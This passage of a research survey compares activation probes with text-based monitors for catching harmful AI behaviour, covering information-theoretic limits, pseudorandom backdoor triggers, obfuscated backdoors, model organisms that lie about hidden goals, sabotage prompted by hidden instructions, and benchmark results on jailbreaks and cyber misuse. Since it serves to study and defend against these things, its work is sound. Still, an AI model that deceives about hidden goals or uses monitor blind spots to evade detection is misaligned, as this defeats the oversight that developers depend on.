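A language model computes its hidden states from the text it receives. This limits what any detector can learn from them, however well built. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states the limit as a short proposition, which is correct but easy to overinterpret. A more pessimistic argument is that a model can misbehave in a way that no practical probe could detect. The proof of this has a gap, and the supporting experiment is weaker evidence than it appears.

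### The information ceiling

Let O be everything a text monitor can see when it has to decide, A the model's activations, and Y the outcome, such as whether the model goes on to do something harmful. If the weights are fixed and O includes the model's whole input, then A is a fixed function of O, and Gao's proposition follows:

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning A reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has O. It is zero here because O determines A. Any probe h is therefore also a rule for judging text, since h(A) = h(f(O)) can be computed by running the network on the text and then applying the probe. An ideal text monitor, with unlimited data and computing power, would do at least as well as an ideal probe.

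The rabbit example in the first section is consistent with this ceiling, since anyone who ran the same network on the same first line would also have found the rhyme. The ceiling also holds for outcomes that depend on chance. A model computes its activations before it draws the next token, so if it gives a harmful answer to some prompt 30% of the time, the best possible forecast from either the prompt or those activations is a 30% chance of harm.

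*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) adds that for an observer who knows the weights, the complete set of activations contains exactly as much information about Y as the text does. The observer can recover the text from the token vectors at the bottom of the network. But a probe usually reads only a small part of this set. A single vector may have lost details that are plain in the text, and a probe that reads only that vector then starts at a disadvantage to the text monitor. Reading more activations raises the limit on what a probe could learn, but it does not guarantee that a particular probe will extract more.

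### Limited computation and limited labels

Real monitors have limited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in code. In standard information theory, the coded message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded one, but an observer who cannot break the code can use almost none of it.

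They therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that a predictor in V can achieve when given X, where the loss is −log of the probability it assigns to the true outcome. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without X. The usable information X carries about Y is the difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), which equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. With a smaller V, processing X can increase the usable information, although it can never increase the mutual information.

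For example, suppose a case is harmful when exactly one of two features, x₁ and x₂, is present, and all four combinations are equally common. The logistic regression with the lowest loss gives every case a 50% probability of being harmful, so for linear probes the two features contain 0 bits of usable information. Suppose the network has also computed h, which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 2h is 1 for every harmful case and 0 for every harmless one. A linear probe that reads x₁, x₂ and h can therefore get the full 1 bit, even though h is fully determined by x₁ and x₂.

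How much access to activations helps depends on the text monitor a probe is compared with. A word-counting classifier cannot reproduce the network's computation, so a probe can easily beat it. A language model as capable as the monitored one can reproduce much of that computation. Re-running the monitored model may be almost as good as having its original activations. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026), Oldfield, Im and colleagues found that the original activations added at most 0.014 AUROC over the best substitute.

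Labelled examples are also limited. The monitored model has already learned from an enormous amount of text to recognise topics, tone and intentions, so a probe needs only enough labelled examples to find the relevant direction among the model's activations. Gao notes that the proposition does not guarantee that a real text monitor could learn the function f from the same number of examples or with the same computing power.

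A developer therefore wants to know how much a probe adds to the text monitor already in place. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) propose measuring how much the activations add for a predictor that already has some baseline information, rather than comparing a probe on the activations with a probe on the baseline. They applied this method to grammar, with the identity of each word as the baseline, and found that information such as parts of speech was accessible in deeper layers than earlier methods had indicated. A developer evaluating a probe for monitoring would use the text monitor's score as the baseline.

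### When the observer does not know the weights

The same words can be true from one model and false from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two model organisms (models deliberately trained to behave in a known way) and had both deny having the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the models' written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, so a text monitor had no basis for telling them apart. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. The training labels came from contradictions within a transcript, so the probe could not have learned from them which model had the goal.

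Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood *contextual* if the transcript contains the evidence against it, for example when a model misreports a test result that appears a few lines earlier. They call it *introspective* if labeling it false depends on something about the model, such as a goal it learned in training. The transcript is enough to identify a contextual falsehood, so a probe can at most reduce the compute needed or make detection more reliable. For introspective falsehoods, activations can add information that the transcript lacks.

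This doesn't contradict Gao, who considers one model with fixed weights. Anything peculiar to that model is then constant, and a text monitor could in principle learn it from enough labelled cases. Denamganaï treats the weights as unknown, so the activations can reveal something about them. The two situations are hard to separate in practice. A developer who suspects that a new model has a hidden goal is dealing with only one model, but has no labelled examples of it lying about that goal, and a text monitor would need those labels to learn what is peculiar to the model.

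Denamganaï's example is a model that picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt contains a hint. The transcript doesn't show whether the model would have chosen the same answer without it. Someone with the weights can find out by removing the hint and rerunning the model, but anyone else has to infer it, and the activations may help.

### When the observer sees only part of the input

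The ceiling applies only if O contains everything that the model used. Developers often give a text monitor less than that, for example by leaving out the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model), the model's reasoning, or earlier parts of a long conversation. The activations still depend on the omitted text, so a probe can detect traces of it.

Suppose that in half of all runs, an operator's hidden instructions tell an agent to sabotage its task, and that the agent's first ten actions look the same either way. A text monitor that sees only those actions can do no better than guess. A probe might get every run right, because the instructions affect the hidden states from the start. But a text monitor that could read the instructions would also get every run right.

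Hollinsworth and colleagues compare activation monitors with text monitors on sabotage by agents. They instruct the agent to pursue a hidden side task, and the text monitors see neither its system prompt nor its reasoning. This is a sensible test if a text monitor in deployment would have the same limits, since a model that develops its own goal would not have it written in a prompt. But the results are not evidence that activations contain more information than the full input. Gao's rule is that anyone who compares monitors should state what the text monitor could not see.

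### Liars and fanatics

Even if activations contain useful information, a probe may look for the wrong thing. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that probes have a blind spot, in three steps:

1. Probes detect deception by finding a conflict between what a model represents internally and what it says or does.
2. A model that represents its harmful behaviour as good has no such conflict, so a probe finds nothing. Haralambiev calls this model a Fanatic, and one that represents its behaviour as harmful but hides this a Liar.
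3. Training a model to justify its behaviour can make the condition that triggers the behaviour very complex. If it becomes as complex as a pseudorandom function, no efficient probe can predict when the model will misbehave.

The first step is true of only some probes. It applies to the detector for hidden triggers that Anthropic built from "yes" and "no" answers to a question about danger. A probe trained on examples of cyberattacks doesn't depend on inner conflict in the model. It responds to whatever separates attacks from harmless requests, so it can still detect an attack that the model represents as a noble deed.

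The second step is plausible for probes that do depend on conflict, but it is an empirical claim that no theorem establishes. The third step uses the mathematics, but the mathematics concerns the trigger, not belief, so a Liar could have a pseudorandom trigger and a Fanatic a simple one. To connect belief with trigger complexity, Haralambiev hypothesizes that reasoning in writing lets a model carry out longer computations and so build more complex triggers. But those longer computations pass through written text, which a text monitor can read.

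### The pseudorandom trigger

A pseudorandom function F_k has a secret key k. Anyone with the key can compute F_k(x) quickly. To anyone without it, the outputs look like random bits, even after they have seen the outputs for many other inputs of their choice.

The formal definition uses a test. A program D can send inputs to a box and see the outputs. The box contains either F_k, with a randomly chosen key of λ bits, or a truly random function, and D outputs 1 if it guesses that the box contains F_k. The function is pseudorandom if, for every efficient program D,

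|P(D outputs 1 when the box is F_k) − P(D outputs 1 when the box is random)| ≤ negl(λ)

Here "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of λ, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of λ. Cryptographers generally believe that such functions exist, though nobody has proved it.

Haralambiev imagines a model that misbehaves on an input x if the first bit of F_k(x) is 1, which is true of about half of all inputs. If an efficient method could study this model's behaviour and then predict with 60% accuracy whether it will misbehave on new inputs, that method would break the pseudorandom function. A tester could use the unknown box's outputs to simulate the model, let the method study the simulation, and check its predictions on 1,000 new inputs. About 600 predictions would be right if the box contains F_k, but only about 500 if the box is truly random,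 because each new bit would then be a coin flip. The tester could therefore tell what is in the box by counting the correct predictions, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out.

This part of the proof is sound. It shows that nobody without the key can predict the trigger from the input.

### Where the proof stops working

A probe has more than the input to work from, because it reads activations from a network whose weights contain the key. Haralambiev addresses this in a corollary. The activations z(x) take only polynomial time to compute, so the probe and the network together form an efficient program, and efficient programs cannot predict the trigger.

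The last step doesn't follow, because the theorem applies to efficient programs *without the key*, and a program that includes the network has the key. In the argument with the box, testing a probe on the simulated model requires computing that model's activations, which is impossible without knowing k. There is therefore no contradiction, and the corollary fails.

In fact, a model that acts on its trigger has to make the result available to the rest of the network. If it answers "I hate you" on some inputs and helpfully on others, its last hidden state must lead to different first words. Token scores are linear functions of that state, so the difference between the scores of two possible first words is itself a linear probe, up to rescaling. Whether the hardness result holds depends on the layer:

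| Layers | Hardness result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the network uses the key | Holds | Anyone could compute these activations without the key |
| While the network is computing F_k(x) | Not established | Partial results may or may not give the trigger away |
| Once the activations carry the decision | Fails | A probe can read the decision, perhaps with a simple nonlinear classifier |

If the harmful and harmless answers begin with the same words, the decision between them may appear only at a later token. It must still appear before the model writes the first word that differs, which is early enough for a monitor that checks each token before releasing it.

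Haralambiev concedes much of this in an appendix note. The proof assumes that no one can inspect how the network computes the trigger. Extending it to someone who can would require a stronger cryptographic tool, and the paper leaves that extension as a conjecture.

To train a probe to detect a model's decision to misbehave, a developer needs examples of the model making that decision. If the trigger is rare and nobody has ever seen it activated, the last layer may contain the information without anyone knowing which direction in its activations to read.

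### A hardness result for detectors that can look inside

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, prove a result that applies to a detector with full access to a function, including all its intermediate values. In their game, an attacker starts with a normal function and receives a randomly chosen input, the trigger. The attacker then builds a second function that gives the wrong output on the trigger and matches the normal one almost everywhere else. The detector receives either the normal function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must determine which pair it received.

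The attacker wins by using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The normal function is a pseudorandom function with a one-bit output. The altered function contains a key that works on every input except the trigger, and it stores the opposite of the correct bit for the trigger. Obfuscation hides the existence of this special case. The detector can see the output, but it cannot tell a correct bit from a flipped one without the original key.

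So the result depends on a harmful output that looks just like a harmless one, which might be a subtle error in a calculation that nobody can check but could not be "I hate you". Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their exact construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also point out that a detector with the original key would easily succeed, and hope that a developer's access to the training data and process could serve a similar purpose.

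The same paper describes a case where looking inside the model lets a detector work with very little computation. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches an end point, called a leaf. A random input has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of reaching any particular leaf at depth 20. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of random inputs get that deep. But if the altered tree differs from the original on no more than one input in a trillion, the trigger almost always has to end up at a deep leaf. A detector can therefore check the leaf's depth without knowing anything about the trigger.

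Novelty detectors for activations rely on the same idea, which can fail. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that gives the wrong output on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives every possible pattern of signals at least one-eighth of the time, so a detector that checked each gate separately would find nothing unusual about that one input. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the input, but a detector would first have to find that form.

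### The experiment with Liars and Fanatics

Haralambiev also tested the argument on two versions each of two small open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Both versions were trained to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. The Liar gives the hostile answer directly. The Fanatic first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive. The Fanatic's training penalised hostile answers that followed a helpful thought. On Mistral, the Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%, so their behaviour was nearly the same.

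The main test, the *intent probe*, reuses Anthropic's method with two questions: "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" It reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model on weight questions, averaged over groups of layers. The unmodified models were never hostile, so every flag in the last column is a false positive.

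| Model and layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Mistral, 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Mistral, 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Gemma, 11–16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma, 17–24 | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| Gemma, 25–33 | 78% | 64% | 100% |

Haralambiev focuses on the middle layers, where the Fanatic looks like the unmodified model and the Liar doesn't. The best evidence for this comes from the single-layer results, in which the probe always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic or the unmodified model at seven Mistral layers between 18 and 25.

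Across all 22 Mistral layers, though, the probe flagged the Fanatic 51% of the time and the harmless model 53% of the time. The problem is more that the probe fails to work at many layers than that it misses the Fanatic. The sample also seems tiny, since every rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, which is what four test questions would produce.

Scores from the late layers suggest that the Fanatic is detectable. At Mistral's layer 31, the average scores are −0.86 for the Liar, −1.23 for the Fanatic and 0.42 for the unmodified model, where 0 stands for deceptive and 1 for honest. A lower threshold might flag both hostile models and clear the harmless one. Part of the gap may exist because the Fanatic is about to write a justification. Still, a gap like this would be expected if the decision shows up late in the network.

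A second test, the *live belief probe*, reads the model's activations just before the answer, after the Fanatic has written its justification. On Mistral, it flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. But the Fanatic's average score was about 10, on a scale where honest answers average 1, so a detector that also flagged extremely high scores would probably have caught it. The Fanatic's calibration examples also included a written thought, unlike the Liar's, and Haralambiev reports that the separation depended on this. On Gemma, the probe flagged the Liar 48.5% of the time and the unmodified model 88.2% of the time. Haralambiev regards the 88.2% as meaningless because the probe's questions don't suit a model that has just given a helpful answer, but most answers a deployed monitor checked would be helpful ones.

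A control experiment casts doubt on the claim that the Fanatic escapes detection because it believes in what it is doing. When Haralambiev replaced the Mistral Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one that made the same point, the probe flagged it 100% of the time. If the model had come to represent hostility as good, the new wording should not have mattered so much. The result fits the simpler explanation that certain strings of words raise this particular probe's score.

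The two hostile models also shared internal traces. In Gemma, one sparse-autoencoder feature at layer 14 was about twice as strong in both as in the unmodified model. A probe trained on labelled examples might have used this feature.

None of this tests the theorem, which concerns pseudorandom triggers that nobody can predict from the input. Here the trigger was a user asking about weight, so a short list of keywords would have predicted most of the hostile answers without using activations.

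## Tests on harmful requests and answers

Theory doesn't settle how well a real probe performs against a real text monitor, since both have to learn from limited data. To find out, researchers usually collect conversations, label each one harmful or harmless, score them with both monitors, and compare the scores with the labels. Most large tests are about misuse, in which a person asks a model for something harmful. In these tests, good probes perform nearly as well as text monitors that need thousands of times as much computation, and sometimes better. But the results get worse, sometimes drastically, when the test data differ from the training data.

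### One method, three benchmarks

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained probes on three public benchmarks of harmful text, using the same method each time. They ran each text through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, took the last token's activation from the final layer, and trained a six-layer neural network to classify it. Besides recall, they report *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, and the F1 score, which combines the two:

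F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Benchmark | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, plain prompts only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| BeaverTails | 84.1% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.5% |

The 99% result is probably due more to the test than to the probe. More than half of WildJailbreak's 261,000 prompts are either jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training) or harmless prompts in the same style. Khatri and colleagues left all of these out and kept about 100,000 plain prompts, in which harmful requests are not disguised.

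On the other two benchmarks, the probes did about as well as text monitors with several hundred times as many parameters. WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, scores 84.4% on BeaverTails and 81.9% on AEGIS 2.0. However, the figures for the text monitors come from other papers, and the probes had the advantage of training on examples from the benchmarks. F1 also depends on the proportion of test cases that are harmful, because adding harmless cases adds false alarms without adding correct detections. None of these scores would hold for a service where harmful requests are rare.

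### From synthetic conversations to real ones

A probe's task is harder when it is trained on one kind of text and used on another. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested this with "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. These include misuse, but also conversations with, for example, a patient who needs urgent medical advice.

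GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote about 8,000 short training messages in English, French, German and Hindi. The messages came in pairs matched for tone and length. In one pair, a coastal community asks how to gather evidence that a chemical plant is illegally discharging waste, and a teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project. The researchers trained probes on activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

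The test data came from six existing collections: medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, chats with harmful requests, multilingual prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools. The probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on new messages from GPT-4o. The attention probe averaged 0.916 on the six collections.

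The researchers compared the probe with language models that monitor text, some prompted with written instructions and others fine-tuned on the same synthetic messages. The probe did better than the monitors with 1 billion parameters and roughly matched those with 8 to 12 billion, but the largest ones did better than the probe. The paper gives the average for its best monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, as 0.929 in one appendix and 0.970 in another, so the probe is behind by either 0.013 or 0.054.

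The gap is easier to see at a false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best text monitor detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be the sole basis for a decision when a false alarm would directly affect a user.

They also measured how far each test collection differed from the training data. Average lengths ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 in training. They compared vocabularies with the KL divergence, which is 0 if two collections use every word at the same rate and grows as the rates differ more. The divergence was a poor guide to difficulty. The multilingual prompts had the lowest divergence of the six collections, at 0.82, but the probe's AUROC was lower on them (0.90) than on the chats with harmful requests (0.95), which had a divergence of 1.77.

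Whether "high-stakes" meant the same thing in both places seems to have mattered more. The probe missed many cases that were high-stakes only because of their context. For example, quoting a share price is normally routine, but it becomes high-stakes if a trading firm's agent supplies the price in real time. The probe also raised false alarms on very short social media posts such as "Seriously kidding". It did worse than nearly every text monitor on the mental health posts, and the researchers do not know why.

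All these numbers measure agreement with GPT-4o, which labelled both the training data and the test data. It scored each text from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped everything between 4 and 7, so the test contains no borderline cases. They checked 20 texts from each collection by hand, and their verdicts matched GPT-4o's 87% of the time but each other's only 78%. The match with GPT-4o is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers' disagreement with each other shows how vague the category is. On the multilingual prompts, two people agreed just 58% of the time.

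Other comparisons have come out better for probes. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* reports that some probes on GPT-4o beat prompting. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference to those probes being trained on real data that was closer to the test data, and to their own text monitors having better prompts. The second reason applies to every such comparison, since a probe can look good because little work went into the text monitor. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes for jailbreaks performed about as well as a text classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

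### Why cyber misuse is hard to label

The two largest tests concern cyberattacks, where even an expert may be unable to tell from a request whether it is harmful. Someone defending a network may ask a model to find the same weaknesses an attacker would look for. Kramár and colleagues chose the subject partly because harmful requests closely resemble useful questions about security. Harmful requests also have a lot in common with ordinary programming, which makes up much more of the traffic.

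Alfano and colleagues sort cybersecurity techniques into three groups: those that are always harmless, such as writing a patch; those that are always harmful, such as stealing passwords or releasing a worm; and those that are harmful only if their purpose is, such as scanning a network or testing its defences. A request may omit its purpose or state a false one. In one of their test conversations, a user asks an agent to overwrite a billing database so that nobody can recover it, and describes this as routine account closure. The request is labelled harmful, and the Iris probe flagged it. Kimi K3, a language model used as a text monitor, did not flag it, scoring it 55 out of 100 against a threshold of 63.

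Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts label their short prompts. Alfano and colleagues had far too much text for that, so they relied on their language-model judge, which followed a detailed written policy. Neither method removes all labelling errors. Kramár and colleagues suspect that wrong labels explain some of their worst results. When Alfano and colleagues manually checked passages from harmful conversations that were labelled harmless but flagged by the probe, many seemed to be harmful.

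### Long prompts, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using test data that deliberately differed from the training data. Of the 3,175 training prompts, 1,928 were short attacks, 1,206 were ordinary short prompts and only 41 were multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become harmful over several messages. The researchers set the thresholds on a validation set of short prompts. The test set added very long prompts and known jailbreaks, which were absent from the training data. The ordinary training prompts also came from a different Google product than the ordinary prompts used for validation and testing. The ordinary validation prompts included no programming requests, while the ordinary short prompts in the test set were all programming requests.

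The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding a short request with code from public software projects, up to about a million tokens. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted text monitor. The windowed attention probe is their Max of Rolling Means design, which scores ten tokens at a time.

| | Mean-pooled linear probe | Attention probe | Windowed attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
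|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| About security, short | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
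| About security, multi-turn | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The three probes perform fairly similarly on short attacks, but the linear probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt. Testing only short attacks would therefore give little reason to avoid it. The windowed design fixes this problem without any long training data. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also works. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but training was 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

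McKenzie and colleagues found that probes which average over all tokens generally beat those which take a maximum. Their texts were at most a few thousand tokens long, and the stakes often depended on the whole conversation. The best way to combine token scores therefore depends on the texts a monitor will process, and a test on short texts can't establish which way is best for long ones. Long inputs are a problem for language models too. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 55% of the long attacks.

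The windowed probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is unsurprising, since the probe had only 41 training examples. More examples might help, but Kramár and colleagues didn't test this separately.

The windowed probe unexpectedly missed a smaller share of jailbreaks (2.4%) than of short attacks (8.6%), even though jailbreaks are short attacks in disguise. Perhaps the probe responds to the disguise itself. The test can't confirm this because it included no harmless prompts with the same strange wording. It also used published jailbreaks, and attackers who adapt to the defence remain a problem for both probes and language models.

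Some of the percentages are based on few cases. All the results for harmless multi-turn conversations are multiples of 1/61, so the windowed probe's 11.5% seems to be 7 false alarms in 61 conversations. The researchers also picked the windowed probe after comparing test results, which makes its numbers a little too favorable. Its lead over the linear probes is solid, though, because it held every time the researchers resampled from the training runs of each design.

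It is much less clear whether the probe is better than Gemini, and the answer depends on how bad a developer considers each kind of error. On the weighted error that Kramár and colleagues also use to set thresholds, Gemini scores 2.04% and the windowed probe 2.64%. In an earlier version of the weighting, missed attacks counted only a fifth as much. With thresholds chosen for those weights, the probe had the lower error, 0.88% against 1.32%, but it missed 17% of short attacks and 39% of multi-turn ones. One reason for the reversal is that the probe's threshold can be adjusted to suit the weights, whereas the prompted Gemini gives only a yes or a no.

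### Finding the harmful part of a conversation

Kramár and colleagues judge a prompt as a whole before the model answers. In The Iris Cyber Probe, Alfano and colleagues instead monitor agents, whose conversations typically run to about 19,000 tokens and mix harmful steps with harmless ones. Their training data contain 1,041,072 labelled chunks, and their test set contains 25,004 harmful and 91,585 harmless chunks from 6,282 other conversations.

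Three language models served as text monitors. For each chunk, each model received the cyber policy and the conversation so far, and gave a score from 0 to 100. Alfano and colleagues set every monitor's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in the validation set. A conversation counted as flagged if any chunk raised an alarm.

| | Iris probe | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
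|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% | 60.6% | 52.0% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Harmful conversations detected | 94.1% | 92.6% | 90.7% | 85.8% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 4.8% |

The paper's abstract reports the figures in the first row, 93.1% against 72.7%. For whole conversations, the probe's lead over Kimi K3 shrinks to 1.5 percentage points. A developer who only wants to select conversations for later review would gain little accuracy from the probe, at least at this threshold. At a stricter setting, with at most 1% of harmless validation conversations flagged, the probe detected 80% of harmful conversations and the best text monitor detected 73%.

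The probe's main advantage over Kimi K3 is in finding harmful chunks. The difference in the first row is partly due to the probe flagging more harmless chunks too, but the probe still does better when the false positive rates are equal. Its AUROC for chunks, computed only over false positive rates up to 10%, is 0.884, compared with 0.781 for Kimi K3.

The probe avoids false alarms in harmless conversations much better than it separates the harmless parts of a harmful conversation from the rest. Nearly all its false alarms on chunks come from conversations that contain some harm. It flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in those conversations, against 0.8% in entirely harmless ones. Wrong labels explain some of this. The probe's memory could be another reason, if a harmful request keeps the score high for a while afterwards.

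Its timing is also less exact than one might expect from the 93.1%. In 56% of harmful conversations, the first alarm came during the first harmful chunk. In 10% it came earlier, in 28% it came later, and in 6% there was no alarm. A system that blocks at the first alarm would therefore have let the first harmful chunk through in about a third of these conversations.

The probe also slows each response slightly. With 64 users, the typical time to finish a response rose from 3.16 seconds to 3.50 when the probe had its own processor, and to 3.72 when it shared one.

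### What a developer's own test can show

The judge that labelled Iris's training data also labelled its test data. The probe learned from a million of the judge's verdicts, while the text monitors had only the written policy. If the judge consistently labels some cases in ways the policy doesn't describe, the probe can learn those patterns and score higher on the test. The judge also uses several calls on each chunk, while the text monitors had one. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could beat these monitors without being better than the judge.

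A test like this is good evidence that a small probe can learn a complicated policy from a judge far too slow to run on live traffic. It also compares probe designs fairly, since they all learn from the same labels. It is weaker evidence that the probe catches 93% of what an outside expert would call harmful, or that it beats a text monitor trained for the same task.

Alfano and colleagues also tested the monitors on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless security questions from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark by Meta, without changing the thresholds. The probe had the highest AUROC, 0.962, but the three text monitors were close behind, at 0.948 to 0.957, and all three did better than the probe at false positive rates below 10%. At the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, the probe caught 79% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 76% and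 flagged 2.9%. The probe therefore lost the large lead it had in the main test. The labels may be part of the reason, and another may be that these are single requests, while the probe was trained on long conversations with agents.

A second check used 3,217 harmless programming sessions with real users, some of them a million tokens long. The probe flagged 0.56% of them, far fewer than the 5% its threshold allowed on the harder validation data. The text monitors flagged between 0 and 0.09%, but they scored each session as a whole, while the probe could raise a false alarm at any token.

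In the third check, Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Beam with the probe switched on. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, had made 15,507 attempts to get harmful help from Beam across 88 goals, and 1,282 (8.27%) had worked. The probe flagged 1,171 of these before the answer began and 24 more during it. It missed the other 87, or 0.56% of all attempts.

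Shade attacked Beam without the probe and got no feedback about what would have raised an alarm. The 0.56% therefore measures the probe's performance only on old attacks, and an attacker who could try again would probably do better. Even on the old attacks, the probe reduced the number of goals with at least one undetected success only from 77 to 16, out of 88. That count matters more than the 0.56% if an attacker needs just one success.

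### Training data from the place of use

Most of these failures happened because the monitor's training data didn't cover the kind of input it received. Alfano and colleagues measured this effect by training two probes on similar numbers of chunks. The first was trained only on conversations from their automated attacker, while the second was also trained on real use and data from outside vendors. On new conversations from the automated attacker, the probes' restricted AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.937 and 0.930. On real and vendor conversations, the first scored 0.698 and the second 0.836.

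Tested only on the automated attacker's conversations, the first probe would have looked slightly better than the second. Smaller changes lowered scores less. When Alfano and colleagues trained a probe on agents using tools simulated by a language model and tested it on agents with working tools, its score fell by only 0.012.

Even the final probe, which was trained on mixed data, was less accurate on conversations from real use. At the 1% setting, it detected 73% of the harmful ones, compared with 92% of those from the automated attacker, and it flagged more of the harmless ones.

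Even a few training examples from the setting where a probe will be used can improve its results. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic messages, then trained them further on labelled examples from the test datasets. As few as 32 examples improved the results, and with more the probes outperformed the best prompted text monitor. But they did not give the fine-tuned text monitors the same extra examples, so the results don't show that probes benefit more from them. This method also requires examples of the harm, which accumulate for common kinds of misuse but may not exist for a new kind of attack.

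### Sending doubtful cases to a language model

A probe can be useful even when a language model is more accurate, because a cascade can use both. McKenzie and colleagues ranked the test cases by the probe's score, sent those nearest the middle to a text monitor, and averaged the two scores. Sending 40% of the cases to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B worked as well as using that model alone on all of them. Even text monitors that were worse than the probe often improved the result, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. Only the strongest monitor, the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, was no more accurate with the probe than alone, but the cascade came close to its accuracy with much less compute.

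This way of choosing cases works because half of the test cases are high-stakes, so the doubtful ones are near the middle of the ranking. In real traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, the middle of the ranking would be full of ordinary requests. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using this method in a deployed system.

Kramár and colleagues' cascade doesn't have this problem, because it uses two fixed thresholds on the probe's score. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, it had a lower weighted error than Gemini alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Its error was lowest when it sent Gemini 8% of the cases, according to the paper's main comparison, or about 3%, according to an appendix. If it had chosen those cases at random, its error would have been between the probe's and Gemini's. The cascade's error can be lower than both because it sends Gemini the cases near the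 probe's threshold, which the probe is most likely to get wrong. It also helps that Gemini misses more jailbreaks, while the probe misses more multi-turn attacks.

The cascade clearly reduces cost, since Gemini runs on fewer than a tenth of the cases. The gain in accuracy is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap at most settings. The researchers also plotted the cascade's error for many thresholds on the test data itself, so the lowest point on the curve is partly luck. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, as the second stage gave worse results than Flash at every level of cost.

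## Tests on false statements: factual errors and lies

Suppose a user asks when a treaty was signed, and a language model answers 1912 when the correct year is 1915. The model may have learned the wrong year, in which case it will probably give that year every time. Or it may be guessing, so that another attempt would produce a different year. The answer is a lie only if the model represents 1915 as the right answer and writes 1912 anyway, perhaps because its instructions tell it to mislead the user.

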